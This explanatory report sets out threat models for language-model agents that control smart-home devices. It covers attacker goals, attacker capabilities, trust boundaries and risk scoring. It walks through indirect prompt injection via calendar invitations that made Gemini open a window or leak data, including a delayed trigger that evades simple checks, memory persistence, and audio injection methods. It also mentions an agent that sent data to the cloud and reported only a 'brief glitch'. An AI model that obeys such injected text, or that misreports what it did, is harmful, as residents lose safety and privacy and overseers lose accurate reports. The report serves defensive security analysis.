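# Threat modelling for language-model agents that control Internet-of-Things devices: attacker goals, capabilities and trust boundaries

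## How language-model agents control devices, and what a threat model is

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday objects with a network connection, such as locks, boilers, cameras and light bulbs. For years people controlled them through apps, timers and voice assistants that recognised a fixed set of phrases. Since 2025 the large technology companies have been replacing those voice assistants with language-model agents. An agent is a language model and the software around it, which together plan steps and issue commands to carry out a request. A threat model is a written account of how somebody could abuse such a system. It sets out what the attacker wants, what the attacker can do, and which parts of the system the defender relies on.

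A conventional bedtime routine runs a list of commands that somebody wrote in advance, such as locking the doors, adjusting the thermostat and turning off the lights. An agent, as Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* describes it, could first check whether the outside lights are still on or the thermostat has an unusual setting, and then decide what to do. This is more useful, but it means that the commands are not fixed in advance and depend on whatever text and readings the model has just received.

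### One request, from speech to a turned lock

An example home has a front-door lock, a motorised window, a boiler, a motion sensor, a camera and a television. Two adults, a child and a guest are staying there. The adults hold the accounts, and the guest has the Wi-Fi password for the weekend. A small computer in a cupboard runs the software that connects the devices. At 11 p.m., one of the adults says, "Make the house ready for the night."

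1. A microphone picks up the wake word, and speech recognition turns the rest into text. Errors can enter even here. The December 2026 release of the home-automation software Home Assistant has a preview feature in which, according to SmartDomotica's *Home Assistant 2026.12*, a larger model on the owner's own server rechecks that somebody really spoke the wake word.
2. The assistant (the software that the adult is talking to) assembles a prompt for the model. It contains the request, a list of devices and their current states, and perhaps some history or the next day's calendar.
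3. The model returns a plan, meaning a sequence of device commands: lock the front door, close the window, turn down the boiler, switch off the television. The plan is only a proposal, and nothing has moved yet.
4. Each step becomes a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with given arguments. Here the function is "lock" and the argument is "front door".
5. The tool call reaches the gateway, the component through which commands to devices are supposed to pass and which can check them on the way. It might refuse to move the window, for instance, because the adults never gave the agent access to it. The agent counts as outside the gateway even when both run on the same machine.
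6. The gateway sends the command to a message broker, a program that distributes messages, and the broker delivers it to the lock.
7. The lock's motor turns the bolt. A physical change of this kind, made by a device on command, is an actuation.
8. The lock reports its new state, the report travels back the same way, and the assistant announces that the door is locked. Such reports, along with sensor readings and device names, make up the home's telemetry. The adult, by now upstairs, knows about the bolt only through this message.

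This chain can run on very cheap hardware. Help Net Security's *LLMs at the edge* describes a prototype by the researcher Alakesh Kalita in which a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist single-board computer, ran the model and controlled a light, a television and a fan in response to typed commands such as "I want to sleep now". The larger of two small models, LLaMA 3, interpreted commands more accurately but took up to 208 seconds to respond. The smaller, Gemma 2B, responded in under 30 seconds but occasionally misinterpreted commands.

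Once the model has decided on a command, the device carries it out quickly. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, timed 150 commands to toggle a light on a home-automation testbed that they use daily. The system confirmed the light's new state an average of about 117 milliseconds after the agent sent its command: 36 to reach the broker, 29 to read the light's current state, 28 to operate it and 24 to verify the result. They estimate that a lock's bolt needs around 500 milliseconds to move, which is enough time for software, but not a person, to notice a bad command before the bolt stops.

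Their testbed also connects its parts in a different order from the example home. The agents publish to the broker first, and a separate machine forwards each message to the home-automation software. Both orders are reasonable, but a check at the gateway covers different traffic in each, so a threat model has to record which order a particular home uses.

### The protocols and the hub

MQTT is a lightweight messaging protocol that many connected devices use. Devices and programs connect to a broker, publish messages under named topics, and subscribe to the topics they need. The lock, for example, might have one topic for commands and another for its status. Zhan and colleagues stress that agents inherit MQTT from the devices they control, and that it was not designed as a secure channel for commands.

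Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, in 2024 (Granados, 2026). In the specification's November 2025 revision, a host is the application that contains the language model, a client is a connector inside that application, and a server is the service that supplies tools or information (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the July 2026 revision, a client can ask a server what it offers before making any other request (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

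A home hub is software that keeps a list of devices, tracks their states and translates commands into the protocol each device uses. The example home uses Home Assistant, an open-source hub that runs on the owner's own hardware. Its developer documentation describes a built-in interface through which a language model can fetch data and control devices. This interface is limited to devices the owner has exposed to the model, and it excludes administrative tasks.

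Home Assistant can act as either an MCP server or an MCP client. In Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the hub is the server, and an outside application such as ChatGPT or Claude uses its tools to operate the home. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* covers the reverse case, in which the hub's own assistant uses outside tools, for example to search the web or consult a note-taking app. The reverse case gives no outside program control of the home, but it brings text written by strangers into the same model that can operate the lock.

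### Products in late 2026

All three big consumer platforms now put a language model between the resident and the device. In February, Amazon opened Alexa+, which uses Amazon's own Nova models and models from Anthropic, to every Prime subscriber in the United States, according to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026). Requests can be vague. Saying "it feels too cold" is enough to change the thermostat, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ expands to Samsung TVs, BMW cars, and more in 2026*. A toolkit that lets manufacturers make all their devices' functions available to Alexa+ is in preview, and Digital Trends' *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* lists the smart-lock brand Yale Home among those it supports.

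Google's Gemini for Home has replaced Google Assistant on the company's speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells. Since the spring, an event the model recognises in a camera picture can also start an automation, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. The assistant was still in early access when Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026) covered its 25 November update, although Google is extending it to six more countries, including India and Brazil. In October, Apple announced HomeView, a household screen with its Siri AI assistant. Users can lock doors by voice with HomeView, according to FutureFive's *Apple launches HomeView smart home screen with Siri AI* (2026). Apple will not sell it in the European Union, where Siri AI is unavailable, according to The Business Times' *Apple unveils new smart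 home products, showcasing updated Siri AI* (2026).

The bigger change this autumn was that hubs opened to agents from other companies. On 16 September Google began early access to Home MCP, which lets Claude, OpenClaw (an agent that people run on their own computers) and any other agent that supports MCP read and control a Google Home. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google still blocks unlocking doors, and that it warns developers that a connected agent can cause "unexpected or even undesired behaviour". Home Assistant followed on 7 October with a one-click MCP server. By default, a new installation offers every language-model interface in the hub, including any that later updates add. Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison à ChatGPT* reports that the owner's device permissions still apply and that only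 administrator accounts can connect.

### Where the agent runs

Zhan and colleagues distinguish three deployment patterns. In the cloud pattern, the model and the loop that acts on its output run on a company's servers, which send commands to the home. There is one place to enforce rules and keep records, but sensor data and requests all leave the house. In the local pattern, the agents run on machines in the home and coordinate through a local broker. The data stays in the home, but an attacker can choose among several modest machines, and no central point enforces rules. In the mixed pattern, local agents handle quick device commands and the cloud does the heavy reasoning, so the home has the weak points of both unless somebody divides the work carefully. HomeView follows the mixed pattern because Siri handles some requests on the device and others on Apple's servers.

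To measure the difference, they recorded ten minutes of local device traffic, covering 280 operations, and found that no bytes went to an outside address. Ten calls to a cloud model sent 64,981 bytes. They concede that the workloads did not match. Their "local" testbed also used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 over the internet, which makes it a mixture of local and cloud by their own definitions. The zero-byte result covers only traffic between agents and devices, not the data sent to the models.

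A home can also switch from one pattern to another without anyone choosing this. When the same researchers gave a phone-based agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its local model could handle, the agent software passed the job to a cloud provider. The agent mentioned a "brief glitch", but no alert or audit record showed that data had left the home. The researchers could detect the transfer only by monitoring the network's address lookups.

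### What a threat model contains

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) presents a threat model for a ground robot that, much like the example home, is controlled through a language model, in this case one that runs in the cloud and sends the robot plans to follow. The threat model has all five parts that any threat model needs.

The assets are what the defender wants to protect. For the robot, the aims are to keep its physical behaviour safe and, as in traditional security, to keep data confidential, unaltered and available. In the home, the assets include a bolt that stays shut at night, the camera footage, and heating that works in winter.

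The adversary is the attacker, described by their goals and abilities. Nagaraja and colleagues list six classes of adversary, including someone who can alter wireless traffic, an outside service that returns malicious content, and a user who types a malicious instruction. The home's list should include the guest with the Wi-Fi password and a stranger who can send one of the adults a calendar invitation.

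A threat model also includes assumptions. In the robot's case, attackers start without privileged access to its computers, and the designers treat the language model as an "untrusted advisor" whose output may be unsafe or wrong. The components that the defender must assume work correctly for the security claim to hold are called the trusted computing base.

A trust boundary is where data or commands pass between parts of a system that rest on different security assumptions. The robot has two trust boundaries, one around the server that directs it and one around the robot itself, and data crosses them at six points. A home needs its own map of the points where data crosses its trust boundaries.

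Exclusions are the attacks that the analysis leaves out, and readers tend to skip them. Nagaraja and colleagues exclude tampering with the model's training, physical destruction and attackers with the resources of a state. Zhan and colleagues exclude all attacks that manipulate the model through text. Their measurements therefore don't show whether text in a calendar entry could make the agent open the window.

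### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Analysts usually find the boundaries by drawing a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people and services outside the defender's control), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. In the example home, the adults, the child, the guest and the cloud model service are external entities. The assistant, the gateway and the broker are processes, the device list and the event history are data stores, and every message in the eight steps above is a data flow. Nagaraja and colleagues draw their diagram twice, once coarsely and once with the server split into its separate programs, because a single "server" box would hide the places where one program passes data to another.

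STRIDE is a checklist to apply to the finished diagram. Each letter stands for a category of threat, and each category applies only to some kinds of element.

| Category | What happens | In the example home | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody poses as another person or program | A program on the guest's laptop sends a command in the assistant's name | External entities, processes |
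| Tampering | Somebody alters data or code | "Close the window" becomes "open the window" on the way | Processes, flows, stores |
| Repudiation | Somebody denies an action and no record can settle it | The door opened at two in the morning and the log names nobody | External entities, processes, stores |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches somebody with no right to it | Motion readings reveal that the house is empty | Processes, flows, stores |
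| Denial of service | A function stops being available | A flood of messages keeps the lock command from arriving | Processes, flows, stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Somebody gains rights that nobody granted | The child, allowed only the television, changes the boiler's settings | Processes |

An analyst can go through the diagram element by element or crossing by crossing. Nagaraja and colleagues chose crossings because the assumptions change there. They also found that familiar network attacks, manipulated sensor input and malicious text often occur at the same crossing, so separate teams with separate lists would each see only part of the danger.

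### Indirect prompt injection

One attack in particular, indirect prompt injection, sets language-model agents apart from earlier home automation. An attacker places instructions in content that the model reads for the user, and the model follows them. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 against applications built on language models.

Suppose the adult's bedtime request also asks what is on tomorrow's calendar. The assistant fetches the calendar and puts its entries into the prompt, next to the request and the device list. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. Training makes it more likely to follow the adult's instructions than instructions in the calendar, but nothing in the prompt enforces that. If a stranger's invitation contains a sentence written for the model, the model's plan may include opening the window. Researchers have used calendar invitations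 in this way to make Google's Gemini operate devices in a real home. The stranger needs no password or access to the network, and the genuine assistant sends the command to the gateway during a genuine session.

STRIDE is older than language models, and the attack doesn't fit neatly into its categories. Nagaraja and colleagues classify the direct version as tampering, where the attacker types the instruction into the robot's own interface. Elevation of privilege would suit the indirect version at least as well, since someone who is only allowed to send a calendar invitation ends up moving a window. Under either category, an analyst will find the threat only if the diagram has an arrow from the calendar to the prompt, which is easy to leave out when diagramming devices such as locks and boilers.

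## What attackers want: unauthorised actuation and other goals

An actuation is unauthorised if nobody entitled to order it has ordered it, directly or through a standing rule, in the circumstances in which it happens. For example, a stranger's calendar invitation might cause the agent to open a window. Unauthorised actuations need to be distinguished from the other unwanted actuations that will occur in a home run through an agent, because a check that stops one kind may not stop another.

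The people responsible for a home decide who is entitled to control its devices, but software can accept commands from someone who isn't entitled. Tech Times' *Programmer Accidentally Hacks 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums Using a PlayStation Controller* (2026) describes Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer who wanted to drive his own vacuum with a games controller. DJI's servers accepted his security token for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, although he was entitled to use only one of them.

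British law makes a similar distinction. Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, an act on a computer is unauthorised if the person who does it, or causes it, lacks the responsibility and right to decide on such acts and does not have the consent of somebody who has them. Including people who cause an act matters for agents because the stranger with the invitation never touches the hub.

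An order can be a request someone has just spoken or a rule someone set earlier, such as "lock the front door at eleven every night". The agent can pass on an order, but it has no entitlement of its own, so a step in its plan doesn't count as an order. Vague requests don't always make clear which actions were ordered. "Make the house ready for the night" clearly covers locking the door but not opening the window. Whether it covers turning off the boiler in January is arguable under any definition.

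The circumstances include the time and any condition attached to the order. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, applies a similar idea to industrial equipment. Its *Unauthorized Message* (2026) covers commands that arrive "without the logical preconditions" for a device's normal function. In one of its examples, tornado sirens across Dallas worked as designed, but attackers had set them off when no tornado was coming.

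### Unsafe, mistaken and unwanted actuation

An unsafe actuation is likely to hurt somebody or damage something, whoever ordered it. An adult is entitled to turn the boiler off in a hard frost, but the pipes may still burst. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also distinguishes unsafe actions from unauthorised ones. It guarantees that unauthorised actions won't execute, but the guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the user's own policy permits.

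In a mistaken actuation, an authorised person gave an order, but a detail went wrong. They may have said "back door" when they meant the front, or the software may have garbled a value.

An actuation can also be authorised but unwanted. When two adults share a home, one may turn the heating down and leave the other cold. Both have the right to set the thermostat, so the gateway should not favour either of them.

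An actuation can fit several of these descriptions at once. If the stranger opens a ground-floor window at night, for example, the actuation is both unauthorised and unsafe.

### Four test cases

An adult asks an agent what is on tomorrow's calendar, and a stranger's message causes the agent to open the window. This actuation is unauthorised because the adult didn't ask for it and the stranger has no right to order it. A check that only confirms who is logged in would still allow it.

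An action can be unauthorised even when there is no attacker and the agent understands the request perfectly. Suppose a child asks the agent to unlock the door. If the adults have given the child control of only the television, unlocking the door is unauthorised. Authorisation can also depend on the time, as when the adults allow the child to unlock the door only between three and four on school days.

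*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines unauthorised actions as tool calls that serve the attacker's objective and not the legitimate user's intent. This definition works well for the stranger's window but helps little with the child, who is the user and gets exactly what the user intended. Entitlement is also easier to write down in advance than intent. A definition based on entitlement does occasionally give an absurd result. If the kitchen is on fire, for example, the child's request is unauthorised even though the door should obviously open. Adults who foresee this can write a rule for it.

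Suppose an adult who thinks in Fahrenheit wants a comfortable room, and the agent sends 72 to a thermostat that expects Celsius. It is more useful to call this actuation mistaken than unauthorised, and unsafe as well if the thermostat obeys, because the adult chose the device, the function and the number, and only the unit was lost. The definition, read literally, would make it unauthorised, since nobody ordered a house at 72°C. However, an order can reasonably cover the system's own errors over a value, but not a value that somebody else supplies. If a program on the guest's laptop changed 21 to 35 in transit, the result would be unauthorised. An order also doesn't cover a different device, so an agent that opens the window when an adult asks about the heating has caused an unauthorised actuation, even though no attacker is involved.

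*Somebody replays an authorised command an hour later.* At six, an adult who is entitled to unlock the front door has the agent do so. At seven, somebody who recorded the command on the home network publishes it again. The lock receives an identical message, but the second unlocking is unauthorised because the adult ordered only one, at six. An unlocking at seven would also be unauthorised if a network fault made the broker deliver the message an hour late.

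### Other goals

Attackers often actuate a device only as a means to another goal, and sometimes they have no interest in actuation at all. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), which used calendar invitations to attack Gemini, lists likely attackers such as a burglar who wants a way in, a boss or spouse who wants to know where somebody is, a marketer, a nosy colleague and an obsessive fan. Several of these people already know the victim, so restricting Google Calendar's automatic entries to invitations from known senders would not stop an attacker such as a spouse.

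**Surveillance.** In one of their demonstrations, a calendar invitation made Gemini open Zoom on the victim's phone and stream video to a meeting the attacker had set up, without moving anything in the home. Azdoufal's token gave him live camera and microphone feeds from some of the vacuums, which were already driving around strangers' homes.

**Silencing an alarm.** An attacker may want to block a warning. MITRE treats this separately from a general loss of reporting, because an attacker can suppress the alarm while every other message arrives as usual. In the example home, the camera would keep recording, but the adults' phones would receive no alert. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) ran test attacks against smart-home agents that include disabling a siren and then unlocking a door.

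**Denying the resident control.** MITRE's *Denial of Control* (2020) also cites the Dallas incident, in which operators couldn't switch off the false alarms from their own headquarters. In November 2026, attackers took over refrigeration systems in at least six European countries. According to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), a Swedish supermarket found its fridges and freezers set to 50°C, and an Athens butcher's shop had its refrigeration set to 150°C. A technician needed two hours to regain control at the butcher's shop. Investigators had found no evidence that AI was involved, and they didn't know who was responsible or why. They blamed outdated controllers connected to the internet and weak or default passwords. A home is open to the same kind of attack if its boiler controller is online with the factory password, even if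 its agent is defended against malicious calendar entries.

Attackers may also want to steal data. Nassi and colleagues made Gemini open a web address that contained the titles of six of the user's meetings, so that the server at that address could log them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) repeats the programmer Simon Willison's three conditions for this kind of theft: the application reads untrusted text, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside. A home agent with a web-search tool meets all three. Motion-sensor history is also worth stealing because it shows when the house is usually empty.

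Attackers may want their instructions to last beyond one conversation so that they don't have to repeat the attack. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. The instructions can stay in a document, email or invitation until the assistant fetches it again, or they can be saved in the assistant's long-term memory, which it loads into every later conversation. In a 2024 demonstration, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory made it keep fetching new commands from a public web page, so the attacker could change the instructions after the original attack.

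**An attacker may want to make an action untraceable.** *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists hiding information from the user as an attacker's goal, for example by moving an important email to a folder that nobody checks. An attacker in the example home might delete the invitation that caused the window to open. Even if the invitation remained, a history that named only the assistant and the adult's session would be accurate but would wrongly suggest that the adult was responsible.

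An attacker can easily combine these goals. A burglar could use the motion history to pick an evening, mute the notifications, open the window and remove the invitation. Only opening the window is an actuation, so a defence that monitors only device commands could detect the attack at just one of the four steps.

### How Nassi and colleagues score risk

A household can't defend against every threat equally, so it needs a way to rank them. Nassi and colleagues adapted a ranking method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, and applied it to 14 threats against Gemini users. They carried out most of the attacks themselves, on their own accounts.

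They first rate the impact of a threat on four scales and keep the highest of the four ratings.

| Level | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight distress | Non-sensitive data leaks |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Some effort to reverse | Serious distress, or a small physical effect such as a boiler turning on | The attacker learns roughly where the user is |
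| Severe | Under $10,000 | Significant effort to reverse | A physical effect with further consequences, such as an open window | Important information leaks, such as the user's meetings |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as an account | Danger to life | Sensitive data leaks, or the attacker records the user live |

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. An average below 0.6 means "very unlikely", and the rating rises one band every 0.6, through "unlikely", "moderately likely" and "likely", to "very likely" at 2.4 and above. The last step is to look up the two ratings in a matrix.

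| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

### Scoring the window

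The table below gives the researchers' likelihood scores for the window attack, first as they carried it out and then assuming Google had adopted a set of mitigations.

| Factor | Original attack | Score | With mitigations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 | A cluster of graphics processors | 1 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate | 2 | An AI researcher | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 | Any time | 3 |
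| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 | How the safeguards work inside | 0 |
| Preparation time | Under a day | 3 | Several months | 0 |
| User interaction | A common request, such as asking about meetings | 2 | The same | 2 |
| Average | 15 ÷ 6 | 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.5 makes the original attack "very likely". The researchers rate the open window's financial impact as negligible and its operational impact as minor. They rate its safety impact as severe because a burglar could climb in, and its privacy impact as critical because somebody could photograph the resident at home. The highest rating sets the overall impact, so a "very likely" attack with "critical" impact gives a critical risk.

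The risk therefore gets the top rating only because of the photographs. Burglary alone would have made it "very high", one step lower. This is odd, because someone can already take photographs through an ordinary pane of glass, and most people would worry more about the burglar.

The paper rates four of the 14 threats as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. It reports that 73% pose a high to critical risk, although ten out of 14 is 71%. It also scores disinformation as very likely and minor, which is a medium risk in its matrix, but lists it as low in the results. Neither error changes the main finding, which follows almost directly from the likelihood scores. Thirteen of the 14 threats have the same likelihood score of 2.5, so the differences in risk come almost entirely from impact.

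With mitigations, the average of 1.17 makes every threat "unlikely". Six threats, including the window, are then rated medium, four low and four very low. This re-rating is a forecast for one design, based on the researchers' estimates of what an attacker would need. They didn't test those estimates by attacking a protected assistant. They assumed stricter separation between Gemini's component agents, a limit on how many tools can run in one go, filters on inputs and outputs, user confirmation, and a comparison of what the assistant does with and without the outside data. These mitigations differ from the ones Google describes, so the re-rating doesn't measure how safe Gemini is today. Google says it added confirmations for sensitive actions, better handling of suspicious links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It reran the original attacks and variations on them in its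 own tests and says the defences held.

### Problems with the scores

The average can hide a single factor that makes an attack unlikely. An attack that needs spyware only a few governments own scores 0 for equipment, but if it is as easy as possible in every other way, it still averages 15 ÷ 6, or 2.5, and counts as "very likely". The paper's own phishing example has a similar problem. It scores 0 for user interaction because the victim has to type in a password or card number for the attack to work, but this lowers the average only to 2.17, which is still "likely".

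The six factors leave out some conditions. The window attack is impossible in a home without a motorised window, or where the owner hasn't let the assistant control it, but neither fact changes the score. Nagaraja (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, proposes attack trees as a better basis for such ratings. An attack tree breaks the attacker's goal down into the steps and preconditions that lead to it. For the window, the invitation has to reach the calendar, the adult has to ask about meetings, the model has to follow the injected text, and the assistant has to have access to the window. If any one of these fails, the attack fails. Drawing a tree takes longer than averaging six numbers, but the defender can use it to find the step that is easiest to block.

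The re-rating is based on a mitigated average of 1.17, just below the 1.2 upper limit for "unlikely". Raising any one factor by one point would bring the average to 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and all six medium risks would become high. This would happen if the attacker needed a month of preparation instead of several, or one server instead of a cluster.

The vehicle standard doesn't prescribe a formula, but one of its worked examples uses weighted points rather than a plain average. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the weights. More points mean a more difficult attack, and the factors are weighted unequally. Up to a month of work adds 4 points, while up to six months adds 17. A total of 13 or less means an attack is highly feasible, and 25 or more means its feasibility is very low. Roughly translated to this scale, the mitigated window attack would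 get 17 points for time, 6 for expertise, 7 for confidential knowledge and 4 for equipment. The total of 34 is well above the threshold for very low feasibility.

Those weights still don't solve a difficulty that Breier and Hou found in hardware attacks on cars. The first attacker may spend months on a method, but once somebody publishes it, the next attacker only has to follow the instructions. The same would happen if somebody published a way past an assistant's safeguards. An attacker who copied it with a laptop and the victim's email address would score 2.5 on Nassi and colleagues' scale, the same as before the mitigations. The lower rating would be wrong until the company blocked that method.

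Reversibility is also hard to rate, because it depends on who is at home. Nassi and colleagues rate the window, boiler and lights as minor on the operational scale because undoing each action takes no special effort. This assumes that somebody is there, notices, and still has control. Two adults at home would soon notice the draught from an open window. If the family is abroad for a week, the window may stay open all week, and the calendar that received the invitation probably lists the trip. The researchers allow for absence on the financial scale, where a boiler that runs unnoticed for days costs money, but not on the operational one. Resetting a fridge is normally trivial, but the Athens butcher's staff had to wait two hours even though they were on the premises and knew what was wrong. A door is also easy to lock again, but locking it doesn't recover anything stolen while it was open.

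Since only the highest impact counts, a better operational score wouldn't change the window's rating. It could change the rating for a deleted calendar event, because the operational scale decides that result. A minor impact makes the risk medium, and a moderate one would make it high. For a home, it would be sensible to score each command twice, once with somebody in and once with the house empty. The scores for the front door and the window would differ, while those for the lights would hardly change.

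## What an attacker can do: from sending a message to holding a credential

An attacker capability is something a threat model assumes an attacker can do, such as sending an email or logging in to the hub. The table orders seven capabilities by the access they need, from a stranger who sends a message to somebody who lives in the house. The order is only rough, since a thief can use a stolen password from another continent, whereas a guest with the Wi-Fi password has to be within range of the router.

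| Capability | Within reach in the example home | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Send content that the agent reads | Any device the assistant can operate, and the adult's calendar and email | Devices the adults haven't exposed to the assistant |
| Make sound or show text in the room | The same devices, through the microphone or camera | Anything while the assistant isn't listening or looking |
| Supply a plug-in or tool | Every device, for a plug-in inside the hub; the model's input, for an outside tool | Direct commands to devices, for an outside tool |
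| Join the local network | The broker and any device that accepts local commands without a login | The adults' cloud accounts |
| Hold a stolen credential | Whatever the server allows that credential to do, from anywhere | Devices under other accounts, if the server enforces the limit |
| Touch a device | The bolt, the boiler's buttons, the computer in the cupboard | Devices in locked rooms, and everything once the person has left |
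| Live in the home, or have lived there, with a valid account | Everything the account allows, often with most of the above | Functions that only another person's account has |

### Sending content that the agent reads

The main example is the set of attacks that Nassi and colleagues carried out on Google's Gemini in early 2025. The attacker needed only a laptop, the victim's email address and a way to get text to Gemini, which could be a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. The victim had to ask Gemini an ordinary question, such as what was coming up that week. For the attacks on the home, the victim also had to make one more ordinary remark afterwards.

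The invitation had to reach the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded. The researchers assume that most people never change this setting. One reason they mention for leaving it unchanged is Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to people that they aren't among the user's contacts.

At the time, Gemini consisted of a main model, called the orchestrator, and specialist agents for the calendar, email, the home and the phone's own functions. Google had tried to stop a problem in one agent from spreading to another. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent returned only its answer, not its working text. But when the calendar agent listed the week's events, its answer included the title of the attacker's invitation, and that title contained instructions. The orchestrator, which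 could start the home agent, now had those instructions in its context.

The instructions told the model to wait until the user said something common, such as "thanks", before opening the window. The victim heard Gemini read out the week's events and said thanks, and then the window opened.

This delay defeats some simple safeguards. For example, a rule against operating a device in the same step as reading outside content would have allowed the window command, because by then the latest input was the victim's polite reply. A safeguard would have to treat the conversation as untrusted for as long as it contained the invitation's text. If the text had reached the assistant's long-term memory, later conversations would have to be treated as untrusted too.

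The researchers sort 14 scenarios into five classes, according to how far the injected text gets.

| Class | What the injected text does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes how the assistant behaves in the current conversation | Offensive speech, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Saves itself in the memory that later conversations load | Disinformation |
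| Tool misuse | Makes the agent that read it misuse its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Gets the orchestrator to start a different agent | Opening the window, starting the boiler, switching the lights |
| Automatic app invocation | Starts another application on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video, sending out meeting titles, sending out emails, spreading a worm |

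Only the three scenarios under automatic agent invocation move or switch anything in the home. That class matters for access control because it lets a stranger who could reach only the calendar use the home agent's permissions. Automatic app invocation goes further, to whatever the phone's applications can do, but it worked only on Android.

The attacks affected only the researchers' own accounts and surroundings. The paper counts all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but it presents phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks the researchers ran, and it relies on an earlier demonstration by others for disinformation. It also doesn't report how often each attack worked. Google has since replaced the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models involved. The attacks are therefore good evidence that the mechanism works against a real product, but weak evidence about how often it would work against Gemini now.

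The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them. The defence on Google's list that is most relevant to the window is a broader confirmation system. Users now have to approve potentially risky operations, including device control and actions that cross between applications. Google's published defences for Gemini already included confirmations and classifiers, but Nassi and colleagues say that these either failed or weren't yet in place when they ran the attacks. Google gave no figures for its internal tests of the fixes, so outsiders can't tell how often the newer versions fail.

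Some future attackers may need even less. The researchers predicted attacks on assistants that process incoming messages automatically, for example to summarise notifications, where the victim wouldn't have to ask anything. They also predicted attacks using a fake restaurant listing on Google Maps with instructions in its name. This would affect anyone who asked for somewhere to eat nearby, and the attacker wouldn't need an email address.

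An attacker who can only send messages is seriously handicapped because they can't see the result. The stranger who sent the invitation doesn't know whether the window opened. To find out, they would have to make the assistant send something back, as in the browser and video attacks, or look at the house in person.

### Making sound or showing text in the room

A microphone picks up everyone in the room and any loudspeaker. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who plays a disguised instruction while the user is talking to an agent. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. Some of the disguises use ultrasound, which a microphone's imperfections turn back into speech. Others distort the instruction until people take it for noise. Still others leave it audible but speed it up or put it in a language the user doesn't understand.

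The instruction has to compete with the user's voice, so the researchers made it louder, fitted it into the few seconds when the agent was listening, and worded it to resemble a system notice or a new task. They generated 2,160 attack recordings for eight kinds of situation, including smart-home control, and tried the attacks on 11 agents. The average success rate against a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro was 69.1%.

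That figure measures which instruction the model followed in a sandbox with simulated tools. Liu and colleagues warn that a real product might not have carried out the same action. They also tried selected attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, and found that volunteers had trouble hearing or understanding some of the instructions. In the example home, the attacker would need a loudspeaker near the microphone while an adult was speaking to the assistant. The guest could do this with a phone, but a stranger in the street probably couldn't unless the window was already open.

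A different audio attack does not require the attacker to be in the house, but it requires much more knowledge of the model. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2026) describes a way to hide instructions in an existing recording, such as a song, by altering it so slightly that the changes sound like natural echo. To find the right changes, the attacker calculates how small adjustments to the sound wave affect the model's output. This requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves.

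The researchers prepared each recording against many different user requests so that it would work whatever the user asked. Average success rates across 13 models ranged from 79% to 96% on requests that weren't used in the preparation. Chen told IEEE Spectrum that the preparation takes about half an hour, according to Futurism.

Keeping a commercial model's weights secret protects it less than one might expect, because companies often publish the weights of closely related models. Using recordings made on their own computers, Chen and colleagues got voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to run sensitive searches, download malicious files and email out a user's information. Microsoft replied that the study had tested the model directly, and that developers can add further protection in the applications they build around it. This is a fair point about the Azure result, but it leaves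 the application's developer responsible for protecting the home.

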